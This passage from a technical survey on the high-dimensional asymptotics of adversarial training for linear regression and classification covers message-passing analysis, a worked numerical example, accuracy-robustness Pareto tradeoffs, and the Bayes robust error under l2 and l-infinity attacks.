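GAMP requires a loss that separates over examples, but the attacker's shift $\varepsilon_t\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta/d}$ makes every example's loss depend on all the weights. Tanner and colleagues remove this coupling by introducing a separate variable $P$ with the constraint $dP=\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$. If $P$ is known, the loss of example $i$ is $g(y_iz_i-\varepsilon_t\sqrt P)$, which depends only on its own prediction. A Lagrange multiplier $\hat P$ enforces the constraint and adds $\frac{\hat P}{2}\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$ to the penalty.

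Their algorithm, advGAMP, runs the iteration above and refreshes both variables in every round:

$$P=\tfrac1d\,\theta^\top\Sigma\theta,\qquad \hat P=\frac{\varepsilon_t}{\sqrt P}\,\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^n y_if_i .$$

A short calculation shows that a fixed point solves the adversarial problem. When the iterates stop changing, the correction cancels and $z=X\theta/\sqrt d$. Each $f_i$ is then minus the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to its prediction, and the weight update gives

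$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}X^\top f=\lambda\theta+\hat P\,\Sigma\theta .$$

This condition sets the gradient of the full adversarial objective to zero, where the term $\hat P\,\Sigma\theta$ comes from the attacker's shift. The objective is convex, so the fixed point is a global minimizer.

The gradient also resolves a discrepancy in the published equation for $\hat P$, which has a minus sign in the main theorem of Tanner and colleagues but a plus sign in their appendix. Both versions contain an extra factor of $1/2$ that does not match how $\hat P$ enters their other equations. For a decreasing loss, $y_if_i$ is never negative, so $\hat P$ must be positive. The formula above has the right factor for a penalty of $\frac{\hat P}{2}\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$.

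Tanner and colleagues derive the asymptotic equations by first holding $P$ and $\hat P$ fixed. This leaves an ordinary convex training problem with a modified loss and penalty, for which earlier work by Loureiro and colleagues had already proved the equations. The averages in the updates for $P$ and $\hat P$ also converge, which gives the two remaining equations. For isotropic inputs and $\Sigma=I$, the result is state evolution with $\lambda+\hat P$ in place of $\lambda$ and with $P=q$.

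In the real problem $P$ depends on the data, so results for fixed values of $P$ are not enough, but convexity can be used to extend these results. Replacing the constraint with $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta\le dP$ does not change the solution, because a larger $P$ only raises the loss. The minimum over $\theta$ is then a convex function of $\sqrt P$, and convex functions that converge at every point also converge uniformly on bounded intervals. If the limiting function has a unique minimizer, the value of $P$ found in training converges to it.

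### Comparing the three routes

| Route | Requirements | Rigour | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian comparison | Gaussian data matrix, convex problem | Theorem about the minimizer | A min-max problem over a few scalars |
| Replica method | Assumed symmetry between replicas (copies of the model trained on the same data), extrapolation from integer powers to the power zero | Calculation without proof | Saddle-point equations, even for some non-convex problems |
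| Message passing | Gaussian data matrix, pseudo-Lipschitz updates | Theorem for any fixed number of rounds, plus an argument linking the fixed point to the minimizer | A training algorithm, its error in every round, and the saddle-point equations |

The replica method applies more widely than Gaussian comparison, which matters for simpler attacks. In an appendix, Tanner and colleagues use it to derive equations for an attacker who takes a single gradient step, which shifts the margin by $\varepsilon_t\,\theta^\top\Sigma\theta/(\sqrt d\,\|\theta\|_2)$. They say that they believe a theorem also holds. When the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is more than twice the smallest, the shift is not a convex function of $\theta$. Gaussian comparison then does not apply directly, and a fixed point of message passing need not be a global minimizer.

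Malik and Hassibi explain why the comparison theorem and message passing lead to the same equations. For regularized regression, they identify one of the theorem's two Gaussian vectors with the noise in the input to the weight update, and the other with the noise in the corrected residuals. The scalar saddle point also determines the size of the Onsager correction. Their derivation assumes that the original and simplified problems have the same solution for some choice of the two vectors, and that these vectors remain independent and Gaussian. It therefore explains the agreement but does not replace either proof. It also covers only separable losses and penalties, so applying it to adversarial training would first require fixing $P$.

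### Solving the equations

Javanmard and colleagues suggest gradient descent on their low-dimensional min-max problem, which is convex in some variables and concave in the others. Taheri and colleagues instead iterate the saddle-point equations until the values converge. Each iteration computes the hatted variables from the current order parameters and then updates the order parameters.

The solver can safely start from a known solution, such as ordinary training at $\varepsilon_t=0$. To trace a curve, one can raise $\varepsilon_t$ in small steps and start each solve from the previous answer. If the values oscillate, it helps to damp the updates by replacing $x$ with $(1-\eta)x+\eta x_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. Damping changes the path but not the fixed point. When the training problem has a unique minimizer, runs from different starting points should agree.

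In classification, integrating out the teacher's output analytically leaves a one-dimensional Gaussian integral for each of the two labels. Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a weighted sum over a few dozen points, works well for the smooth logistic loss, although computing the proximal operator takes a few Newton steps at every point. The hinge loss has a closed-form proximal operator with kinks, and splitting the integral at the kinks is more accurate.

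Some failures come from the training problem rather than the solver. If the training set is robustly separable, some weight vector classifies every point correctly under all allowed perturbations. Doubling that vector doubles all the worst-case margins, so without regularization the logistic loss keeps falling toward zero and no minimizer exists. The iteration then makes $q$ grow without bound. A small ridge penalty keeps $q$ finite, though often large. Taheri and colleagues use a penalty coefficient of $10^{-4}$, and Tanner and colleagues use $\lambda=10^{-3}$ in most of their plots. A negative $V$ is another sign of failure, since $V$ is the inverse of a curvature. This happens in unregularized least squares below $\alpha=1$, where the formula $V=1/(\alpha-1)$ gives no valid solution.

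### A worked example

Consider adversarial least squares with $\alpha=2$, $\sigma^2=1$, $\rho=1$, $\varepsilon_t=0.5$ and an $\ell_2$ attacker. Write $b^2=\rho-2m+q$ for the excess risk, $R^2=\sigma^2+b^2$ for the standard risk and $s=\varepsilon_t\sqrt q$ for the attacker's shift. The proximal operator turns a corrected residual $a$, which is Gaussian with variance $R^2$, into the training residual

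$$r=\mathrm{sign}(a)\,\frac{\max(|a|-Vs,\,0)}{1+V}.$$

Residuals smaller than $Vs$ become exactly zero. With $t=Vs/R$, the share that stays nonzero is $p=2\Phi(-t)$, and all the Gaussian integrals have closed forms:

$$\hat P=\frac{\alpha\varepsilon_t}{\sqrt q}\Big[\frac{2R\,\phi(t)-Vsp}{1+V}+s\Big],\qquad \hat V=\frac{\alpha}{V}\Big(1-\frac{p}{1+V}\Big),$$

$$\hat q=\alpha\Big[\frac{R^2\big(p+2t\phi(t)\big)+4sR\,\phi(t)+s^2p}{(1+V)^2}+\frac{R^2\big(1-p-2t\phi(t)\big)}{V^2}\Big].$$

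The updates are

$$V\leftarrow\frac{1}{\hat V+\hat P},\qquad q\leftarrow V^2(\rho\hat V^2+\hat q),\qquad b^2\leftarrow V^2(\rho\hat P^2+\hat q),$$

where the last two use the new $V$. This system has the same solution as the five-scalar problem that Javanmard and colleagues derived by Gaussian comparison. The numbers below come from a fresh calculation rather than from a published table. They start at the ordinary least-squares solution and use no damping.

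| Update | $V$ | $\hat P$ | $q$ | $b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.70 | 0.892 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 1.06 | 0.698 | 0.452 |
| 3 | 0.322 | 1.22 | 0.640 | 0.428 |
| 4 | 0.312 | 1.29 | 0.620 | 0.422 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 1.31 | 0.612 | 0.421 |
| limit | 0.308 | 1.32 | 0.608 | 0.421 |

After the first few updates, each pass shrinks the remaining error in $q$ to a little over a third of its previous size, and about ten passes give the digits shown. At convergence, $p\approx0.92$, so the trained model fits about 8% of the training points exactly.

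The standard risk is $1+0.421\approx1.42$. Putting $R^2$ and $q$ into the earlier formula for robust error gives a robust risk of about 2.31 for a test budget of $\varepsilon_g=0.5$. Ordinary least squares has a standard risk of 2.00 and a robust risk of 4.10 on the same problem.

Several known results provide checks:

- As $\varepsilon_t\to0$, $\hat P$ vanishes and the equations return $b^2=\sigma^2/(\alpha-1)=1$.
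- No method can beat the Bayes-optimal excess risk for a teacher with independent standard Gaussian entries. Ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ attains it. Setting $s=0$ and $\hat P=1$ in the equation for $V$ gives $V^2+2V-1=0$, and the excess risk equals $V=\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$. The computed value of 0.421 is slightly higher, as it must be.
- For a large enough budget, the best weight vector is zero. Comparing the attacker's penalty with the gradient of the squared loss at $\theta=0$ shows that this happens when

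$$\varepsilon_t^2\ge\frac{\pi}{2}\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac{\rho}{\rho+\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which is $\varepsilon_t\ge1.25$ in the example. Beyond this point $q=0$ and the formula for $\hat P$ divides by zero, so a solver that fails there has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Agreement at finite size

Tanner and colleagues trained classifiers with the logistic loss at $d=1000$ and plotted the mean and its standard error over 20 runs. They report that the results agree well with the theoretical curves for standard, boundary and robust error.

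Taheri and colleagues found the close match at dimension 200 using the hinge loss and Gaussian mixture data, with 3,000 test points in each run. If the true error is 20%, the finite test set alone adds a random error of about 0.7 percentage points per run, or 0.16 points after averaging over the 20 runs. The comparison is therefore a fairly sensitive test of the predicted mean, though the result of a single training run at this dimension can still differ visibly from the predicted curve.

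Simulations of linear models can avoid test-set noise. Javanmard and colleagues inserted the trained weights into the exact risk formulas, so their simulated points varied only with the training data.

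## Results for linear regression

Accuracy and robustness can conflict in linear regression even with unlimited data. With isotropic inputs and an $\ell_2$ attacker, two scalar equations describe the best possible trade-offs between the two. These trade-offs serve as a benchmark for adversarial training on finite data.

### The tradeoff with unlimited data

Javanmard and colleagues first consider all linear models, regardless of how they were obtained. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model lowers its standard risk or its robust risk without raising the other. Both risks are convex in the weights, so minimizing $\mu$ times the standard risk plus the robust risk for every $\mu\ge0$ traces the Pareto-optimal models.

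The two risks depend on $\theta$ only through its length and its distance from the teacher. Among all vectors of a given length, the closest to $\theta_0$ is a multiple of $\theta_0$. Every Pareto-optimal model is therefore a shrunken teacher, $\theta_0/(1+\gamma)$, and $\gamma$ solves

$$\gamma=\frac{\varepsilon_g^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon_g A}{1+\mu+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon_g/A},\qquad A=\sqrt{(1+\gamma)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{\rho}+\gamma^2}.$$

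$A$ is the standard deviation of the residual divided by $\sqrt q$, the length of the shrunken weights. The model is most robust at $\mu=0$ and approaches the teacher as $\mu\to\infty$.

For $\sigma^2=\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon_g=0.5$, iterating the two equations with $\mu=0$ gives $\gamma\approx0.933$, so the most robust model is the teacher multiplied by about 0.517. The two risk formulas then give the following values.

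| Factor on the teacher | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.517 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The teacher is slightly less robust than a model that always predicts zero. The standard risk has its minimum at the teacher and is flat nearby, so small changes to the teacher's weights barely raise it. Shrinking the weights by 10% raises the standard risk by 0.01 and lowers the robust risk by 0.11. Once the weights are scaled by less than 0.517, shrinking them further raises both risks, so those models are not Pareto-optimal.

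When the attacker is strong enough, $\theta=0$ minimizes the robust risk. Differentiating the risk at $\theta=0$ gives the threshold $\varepsilon_g=\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\sqrt{\rho/(\rho+\sigma^2)}$, which is about 0.89 in the example. With $\mu=0$, the equations for $\gamma$ have no finite solution above this threshold.

The conflict also depends on label noise. If $\sigma=0$, the teacher makes no errors on clean inputs, so the attacker's cross term, which multiplies the residual by the length of the weights, is zero. Shrinking the teacher creates residuals and makes this term positive. For $\varepsilon_g$ up to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, this increase outweighs the gain from shorter weights, and the teacher minimizes both standard and robust risk.

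### From finite data to the Pareto curve

As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the adversarial training loss approaches the robust risk for an attacker with budget $\varepsilon_t$ (up to a factor of one half), and its minimizer is again the teacher scaled down. In the example, the scaling factor is 0.517 for $\varepsilon_t=0.5$, 0.8 for $\varepsilon_t\approx0.23$, and 1 for $\varepsilon_t=0$. Raising the training budget from zero to $\varepsilon_g$ traces the whole Pareto curve. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every point on the curve has a matching training budget, and their plots for several values of $\alpha$ show the finite-data curves approaching it.

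The next table comes from solving the saddle-point equations for $\sigma^2=\rho=1$ and a test budget of 0.5. For $\alpha<1$, ordinary training means choosing the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

| $\alpha$ | Standard risk, $\varepsilon_t=0$ | Standard risk, $\varepsilon_t=0.5$ | Robust risk, $\varepsilon_t=0$ | Robust risk, $\varepsilon_t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
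| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 2.31 |
| 1 | diverges | 1.88 | diverges | 3.32 |
| 0.6 | 2.90 | 2.47 | 5.39 | 4.44 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 4.42 | 4.20 |
| 0.2 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.93 | 2.93 |

At $\alpha=10$, adversarial training is already close to its limit. With less data, setting the training budget equal to the test budget can be a poor choice. At $\alpha=2$, the matched budget gives a robust risk of 2.31, whereas a training budget of 1.25 or more returns the zero vector, which has a robust risk of 2.00. The larger budget does better because it also suppresses the variance from having few examples. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, likewise found in simulations with several kinds of data that the best training budget was not always the test budget.

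### Scarce and plentiful data

In the table, adversarial training with $\varepsilon_t=0.5$ lowers the standard risk, which is measured on clean inputs, from 2.00 to 1.42 at $\alpha=2$ but raises it from 1.11 to 1.25 at $\alpha=10$. Javanmard and colleagues found this pattern in their theoretical curves and in simulations averaged over 100 draws of the inputs and noise.

For $\alpha>1$ they expand the standard risk at small training budgets:

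$$\text{standard risk}\approx\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\alpha-1}-2\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{\sigma^3\alpha^{3/2}}{(\alpha-1)^2\sqrt{\sigma^2+\rho(\alpha-1)}}\;\varepsilon_t .$$

The coefficient of $\varepsilon_t$ is negative at every sample ratio $\alpha$, so with noisy labels a small enough budget always improves clean accuracy. The size of the gain varies greatly with $\alpha$. For $\sigma^2=\rho=1$, the coefficient is about $-9.6$ at $\alpha=1.5$, $-3.2$ at $\alpha=2$ and $-0.2$ at $\alpha=10$.

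The update for the excess risk, $b^2=V^2(\rho\hat P^2+\hat q)$, shows why adversarial training reduces this risk and why the gain is limited. The attack acts partly like a ridge penalty of strength $\hat P$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon_t$ when the budget is small. The bias from shrinking the teacher, $V^2\rho\hat P^2$, then grows like $\varepsilon_t^2$, while the variance, $V^2\hat q$, falls linearly in $\varepsilon_t$. The drop in variance therefore outweighs the added bias at first. When data are plentiful, there is little variance to remove, so the added bias soon exceeds the drop in variance as $\varepsilon_t$ increases.

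At $\alpha=10$, the standard risk is lowest near a budget of $\varepsilon_t=0.12$, where the excess risk is 0.099, compared with 0.111 for ordinary least squares. Adversarial training is less accurate than ordinary training when the budget exceeds about 0.23. Javanmard and colleagues read from their plot that the standard risk starts to rise at about 0.15. So their statement that adversarial training hurts accuracy when data are plentiful applies to budgets above a small value that shrinks as $\alpha$ grows.

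The gain also depends on noise. With $\sigma=0$ and $\alpha>1$, ordinary least squares recovers the teacher exactly, and adversarial training cannot improve its accuracy.

### Double descent under attack

Javanmard and colleagues also plot the standard risk against $1/\alpha$, the number of weights per example. The risk still rises to a peak and then falls, but with a larger training budget the peak is lower and occurs at a larger value of $1/\alpha$. In the table, the risk for $\varepsilon_t=0.5$ peaks at about 2.47 near $\alpha=0.6$, while the risk for ordinary training diverges at $\alpha=1$. The risk is lowest when data are plentiful, as it is without an attacker.

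They describe this as a shift in the interpolation threshold. A theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues helps explain it. When there are more weights than examples, adversarial training returns the shortest interpolating solution for every training budget up to a positive threshold. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already shown that small budgets lead to interpolation, and the later paper gives the exact threshold.

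The cause is the term proportional to $\sum_i|r_i|$ in the expanded training loss. This term has a kink wherever a residual is zero, which can keep the residual at exactly zero even when other terms in the loss favor a nonzero value. The lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights, sets some weights exactly to zero for the same reason. Ridge regression has no such kink and reaches the minimum-norm interpolating solution only as its penalty goes to zero.

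To find the threshold for an $\ell_2$ attacker, write the shortest solution as a combination of the training inputs, $\hat\theta/\sqrt d=\sum_i a_ix_i$. The gradient condition for the adversarial loss then requires

$$\frac{\varepsilon_t}{\|\hat\theta\|_2/\sqrt d}\;n\,|a_i|\le1\qquad\text{for every } i .$$

The example with the largest coefficient $|a_i|$ determines the limit on the budget. Above that limit, fitting this example exactly gives a higher adversarial training loss than leaving a small residual.

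Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed the abrupt switch on synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 features. They also found that the threshold grows with the number of features.

For isotropic Gaussian inputs, symmetry makes the coefficients $a_i$ behave like independent Gaussian variables when $n$ is large. The largest of them is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times their typical size, which gives a threshold of approximately

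$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\ln n}},\qquad \tau=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\frac{\sqrt q}{R},$$

where $q$ and $R^2$ are the squared length and the standard risk of the shortest solution. With $\sigma^2=\rho=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $n=500$, this is about 0.22. The threshold goes to zero as $n$ grows, though very slowly, so in the exact proportional limit no positive budget lets the model fit every point.

At $\alpha=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_t=0.5$, the model can still fit most training points, with the saddle-point equations giving zero residuals for about 87% of them. At $\alpha=0.2$, nearly every residual is zero, and the two columns for standard risk agree.

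The scale $\tau$, which is 0.11 at $\alpha=0.9$, 0.57 at $\alpha=0.6$ and 1.87 at $\alpha=0.2$, also explains the position of the peak. Near $\alpha=1$, a budget of 0.5 is much larger than $\tau$, and adversarial training behaves like a strong penalty that prevents the divergence. At small $\alpha$, the budget is well below $\tau$, so the model almost interpolates and its risk follows the descending branch of the curve for ordinary training. The peak lies between these regimes, where the budget and $\tau$ are comparable. Below $\alpha=1$, small budgets therefore have almost no effect on the standard risk, which begins to fall only as the budget approaches $\tau$.

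### Adversarial training as regularization

At the other extreme, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for any data set the zero vector is optimal exactly when

$$\varepsilon_t\ge\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1},$$

where the numerator uses the attacker's norm. For Gaussian data and $\ell_2$ attacks, the large-sample limit of this condition is the formula for the zero solution used earlier to check the solver.

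Between the two extremes, $\ell_2$ adversarial training resembles ridge regression and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training resembles the lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues varied the strength of each method on a diabetes data set with 442 patients and ten variables, and found that the lasso and $\ell_\infty$ training gave nearly the same sequence of coefficients. Below the interpolation threshold, $\ell_\infty$ training gives the interpolating solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which tends to be sparse.

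Choosing the budget can be easier than choosing a lasso penalty. In their error bound for the lasso, the penalty must exceed a multiple of $\|X^\top w\|_\infty/n$, where $w$ is the vector of label noise. Doubling the noise doubles this requirement. The corresponding bound for adversarial training requires

$$\varepsilon_t>\frac{3\,\|X^\top w\|_\infty}{\|w\|_1},$$

in which the size of the noise cancels. One can therefore choose a suitable budget without knowing the noise variance. The bound itself still grows with the noise, and it concerns predictions at the training inputs rather than at new ones.

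They also predicted a wheat trait from genetic data. With 1,000 features, tuned lasso and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training had much lower test error than the interpolating solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. With more features, the three methods performed similarly. The experiment supports the view that regularization improves clean accuracy less as models become heavily overparametrized, but it leaves open whether the same is true for robustness.

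### Interpolation can hurt without noise

Regularization can improve robustness even when it does not improve clean accuracy. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, trained ridge regression on noiseless labels without an attacker. At test time, an attacker could move inputs only orthogonally to the teacher, so attacks never changed the correct answer.

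They split the student's error into two parts. The parallel error is the amount by which the student falls short of the teacher along the teacher's direction, and the orthogonal error is the length of its component in all other directions. With $\rho=1$, write $a$ and $b$ for their normalized lengths. The robust risk is

$$a^2+(1+\varepsilon_g^2)\,b^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon_g\,b\sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

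The standard risk, $a^2+b^2$, weights the errors $a$ and $b$ equally, while the attack increases the risk only when $b$ is positive. A ridge penalty raises $a$ and lowers $b$. For noiseless data with $\alpha<1$, the standard risk is lowest as the penalty goes to zero and is flat there, so a small penalty barely reduces accuracy. The robust risk falls as soon as the penalty rises from zero, because $b$ becomes smaller.

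At $\alpha=0.2$, with five weights per example and a test budget of 0.4, the shortest interpolating solution has a standard risk of 0.80 and a robust risk of 1.05, which is worse than the zero predictor's risk of 1. The ridge penalty that minimizes robust risk lowers it to 0.98 but raises the standard risk to 0.88. At $\alpha=0.5$, the best penalty reduces robust risk by less, from 0.77 to 0.75. The plots by Donhauser and colleagues also show that the best penalty grows with the number of weights per example. They chose the penalty using the true risk, which a practitioner would have to estimate, for example by cross-validation.

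They remark that $\ell_2$ adversarial training prevents interpolation and so acts much like a ridge penalty. This agrees with the proportional limit, but the theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues contradicts it for finite data sets and small budgets. When the budget is below the threshold, adversarial training returns exactly the interpolating solution that Donhauser and colleagues found to be insufficiently robust. Adversarial training can improve on that solution's robustness only if the budget is large enough to leave some residuals nonzero.

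### An attacker who shifts the whole distribution

The attackers so far can move each input by up to the same distance. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the 2-Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted test distributions, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance the inputs can move to turn one distribution into the other. The attacker can therefore leave some inputs almost untouched and move others a long way.

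For squared loss, it is best to move each input in proportion to its residual. The attack then multiplies every residual by the same factor, and the robust risk becomes

$$\big(R+\varepsilon_g\sqrt q\,\big)^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives the earlier formula for $\ell_2$ attacks, except that the cross term lacks the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. This difference arises entirely because the attacker can concentrate the attack on poorly predicted points.

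With unlimited data and isotropic inputs, the Pareto-optimal models are again multiples of the teacher. Minimizing the new robust risk for $\varepsilon_g<1$ gives the most robust factor explicitly,

$$1-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\rho}\,\frac{\varepsilon_g}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon_g^2}},$$

as long as this is positive; otherwise the zero vector is best. In the example with $\sigma^2=\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon_g=0.5$, the factor is about 0.423. The corresponding standard and robust risks are 1.33 and 1.87, compared with 1.00 and 2.25 for the teacher. The stronger attacker makes more shrinkage worthwhile and widens the gap in standard risk between the most accurate and the most robust model.

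When the inputs have a covariance matrix $C$, Mehrabi and colleagues find that each nonzero Pareto-optimal model has the form $(C+\gamma I)^{-1}C\theta_0$, which is the ridge regression solution with unlimited data. It shrinks the teacher $\theta_0$ most in directions where the inputs vary little, because weights there contribute little to accuracy but still let an attacker change the model's output.

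The effect of correlation on the tradeoff is not monotone. In an example with ten features, both risks of the most robust model first rose and then fell as the correlation between neighboring features increased.

### General norms and correlated inputs

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, ask when a model can be accurate and robust at once, for any attack norm and any input covariance. They also assume unlimited data. In place of the exact robust risk they study a simpler expression,

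$$\sigma^2+(w-w_0)^\top C\,(w-w_0)+\varepsilon_g^2\|w\|_*^2,$$

where the model predicts $\langle w,x\rangle$ and $w_0$ is the teacher. It omits the cross term, which is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the sum of the others. The exact robust risk is therefore between 1 and about 1.8 times the simpler one, and the model that minimizes the simpler expression is within a factor of 1.8 of the best possible robust risk.

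For Euclidean attacks, that model is the ridge regression solution with penalty $\varepsilon_g^2$. In the isotropic example, it equals 0.8 times the teacher and has a robust risk of 1.85, only 5% above the optimum of 1.76.

The excess standard risk of this minimizer is a "free lunch" threshold. If a model is allowed at least this much excess standard risk, its robust risk can be optimal up to a constant factor. When the threshold is close to zero, this level of robustness requires giving up almost no accuracy. In the isotropic example, however, the teacher's robust risk is only 16% above the optimum, a difference too small to detect with results that hold only up to a constant factor. Such results can identify cases where accurate models are far from robust, but the exact formulas are needed to measure moderate tradeoffs.

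Dohmatob and Scetbon consider inputs whose variance along the $k$-th direction falls as a power of $k$, and a teacher whose squared weights fall like $k^{-a}$. They show that for Euclidean attacks the outcome depends on whether $a$ is greater than one.

- If $a>1$, the teacher's length stays bounded as the dimension grows. The teacher itself is robust up to a constant factor, and robustness requires no sacrifice of accuracy.
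- If $a\le1$, its length grows without limit while the variance of its output stays bounded. Small attacks along the many low-variance directions add up to a large error, and a robust model has to give up those directions.

They tested the prediction with ordinary least squares in 10,000 dimensions. As the sample grew, the estimate approached the teacher. The estimate's robust risk approached the optimum for $a>1$ but stayed far above it for $a\le1$, so collecting more data does not make ordinary least squares robust when $a\le1$.

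For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, accuracy and robustness can depend largely on different weights, even when the inputs are isotropic. If the teacher's weights are $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots,\tfrac1d$, their sum grows like $\ln d$, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by $1/\ln d$ can shift the teacher's prediction by about one. Most of this sum comes from the many small weights that barely affect accuracy.

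With a million coordinates, no label noise and a perturbation budget of 0.07 per coordinate, the teacher's robust risk is about 1. Keeping only its first 207 weights lowers the robust risk to about 0.22 and raises the standard risk by 0.005. In the limit, the best robust risk without noise goes to zero, while the teacher's does not.

Sparse teachers tolerate stronger $\ell_\infty$ attacks. If $s$ of the weights are equal and the rest are zero, the teacher's robust risk stays within a constant factor of the best possible until the attacker can move each coordinate by about $1/\sqrt s$ of its standard deviation. Beyond this threshold, predicting zero is within a constant factor of optimal. For a dense teacher ($s=d$), the threshold is of order $1/\sqrt d$, the scaling that keeps the effect of $\ell_\infty$ attacks comparable to the clean prediction in the proportional limit.

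## Results for linear classification

The length of the weight vector affects a regression model's error but not a classifier's. Also, unlike squared loss, a classifier's training loss never penalizes a margin for being too large. Classification and regression errors therefore respond differently to more data and to a larger training budget.

### Two data models

Taheri and colleagues analyze the Gaussian mixture and the generalized linear model. In the mixture, an input of class $y$ is $y\theta_0$ plus Gaussian noise, and the length $V$ of $\theta_0$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, so the two classes overlap. In the generalized linear model, a Gaussian input $x$ has the label $\psi(\langle\theta_0,x\rangle)$, where the link function $\psi$ may be random. A sign link gives noiseless labels, while a logistic link makes labels less reliable near the teacher's boundary.

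For isotropic noise, the robust error in both models depends only on the cosine $c$ between student and teacher and on the scaled attack $\kappa$. The limits are

$$\text{mixture:}\quad \Phi(\kappa-cV),\qquad\quad \text{generalized linear:}\quad \mathbb P\Big(\psi(S)\big(cS+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,G\big)<\kappa\Big),$$

where $S$ and $G$ are independent standard Gaussian variables and, in the second model, $\theta_0$ has length one. $S$ is the teacher's output. Setting $\kappa=0$ gives the standard error. With the sign link, the second formula equals the sum of the standard and boundary errors found earlier. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $c$ and $\kappa$ come from a min-max problem over eight scalars.

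The models differ most when the student matches the teacher. The student's standard classification error is then zero if the labels are noiseless, but in the mixture it is $\Phi(-V)$, or 15.9% for $V=1$, because the classes overlap.

### The Bayes robust error

The Bayes robust error is the lowest robust error that any classifier, linear or not, can achieve with full knowledge of the data distribution. Its value follows from a short argument for a mixture with equally likely classes and isotropic noise of unit variance.

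Suppose the attacker moves every input of class $y$ by $-yz$, where $z$ is a fixed vector within the budget. The attacked data are again a mixture, with centers $\pm(\theta_0-z)$, and every classifier has an error of at least $\Phi(-\|\theta_0-z\|_2)$ on them. To maximize this lower bound, the attacker picks the $z$ that brings the centers closest together.

For an $\ell_2$ attacker, this shortens $\theta_0$ by $\varepsilon_g$, and the bound is $\Phi(\varepsilon_g-V)$ if $\varepsilon_g<V$. A linear classifier with weights along the teacher's direction attains it. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker soft-thresholds $\theta_0$, setting coordinates smaller in magnitude than the budget to zero and shrinking the rest toward zero by the budget. A linear classifier with weights equal to the soft-thresholded teacher attains the bound.

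Taheri and colleagues plot robust error for $\ell_\infty$ attacks of $0.5/\sqrt d$ and $0.9/\sqrt d$ per coordinate. In their example $V=1$ and the entries of $\theta_0$ are Gaussian. The argument above gives these values:

| Budget times $\sqrt d$ | Robust error of the teacher | Bayes robust error | Standard error of the most robust classifier | Share of its weights equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
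| 0.5 | 27.4% | 25.9% | 17.0% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% | 63% |

The teacher has the lowest standard error, 15.9%, so accuracy and robustness conflict here even with unlimited data. They do not conflict under $\ell_2$ attacks on the same mixture, because the teacher's direction is best for both accuracy and robustness.

### Choosing the training budget

Taheri and colleagues ran experiments with the hinge loss, $\ell_\infty$ attacks and a very small ridge penalty. The standard and robust errors both fell as $\alpha$ grew, and the robust error approached the Bayes robust error. The best training budget was usually larger than the test budget and decreased as $\alpha$ increased.

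The limit of unlimited data helps explain why the best training budget falls as data grows. For weights of a given length, the shifted margin of a random point is Gaussian, and only its mean depends on the direction of the weights. The expected value of a decreasing loss is therefore lowest in the direction with the highest mean, which is the teacher soft-thresholded at the training budget. Setting $\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon_g$ then gives the Bayes robust classifier. With less data, each weight also contains estimation error. The $\ell_\infty$ attack penalizes the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, so a larger budget removes more of the small weights that are mostly error. This is a likely reason to train against a stronger attacker than the one expected at test time.

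The effect on the standard error depends on $\alpha$:

- When there are many more weights than examples, changing $\varepsilon_t$ makes almost no difference in the plots.
- At moderate $\alpha$, a small budget lowers the standard error.
- When $\alpha$ is very large, raising the budget increases it. The table shows the size of this cost in the limit: training at 0.9 raises the standard error from 15.9% to 19.8%.

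With $\ell_2$ attacks on the mixture, both errors fell as the training budget rose across the plotted range, so the plots show no finite best budget. Taheri and colleagues also prove that, for $V=1$, training with any budget between 0 and 1 achieves the Bayes robust error as $\alpha\to\infty$.

A look at very large budgets explains why strong $\ell_2$ training works so well with limited data. Let $\bar z=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$ be the average of the inputs after flipping the sign of those in the negative class. If the average shifted margin is negative, the zero vector has a lower loss, as the section on the attacker's problem showed. Nonzero trained weights must therefore satisfy

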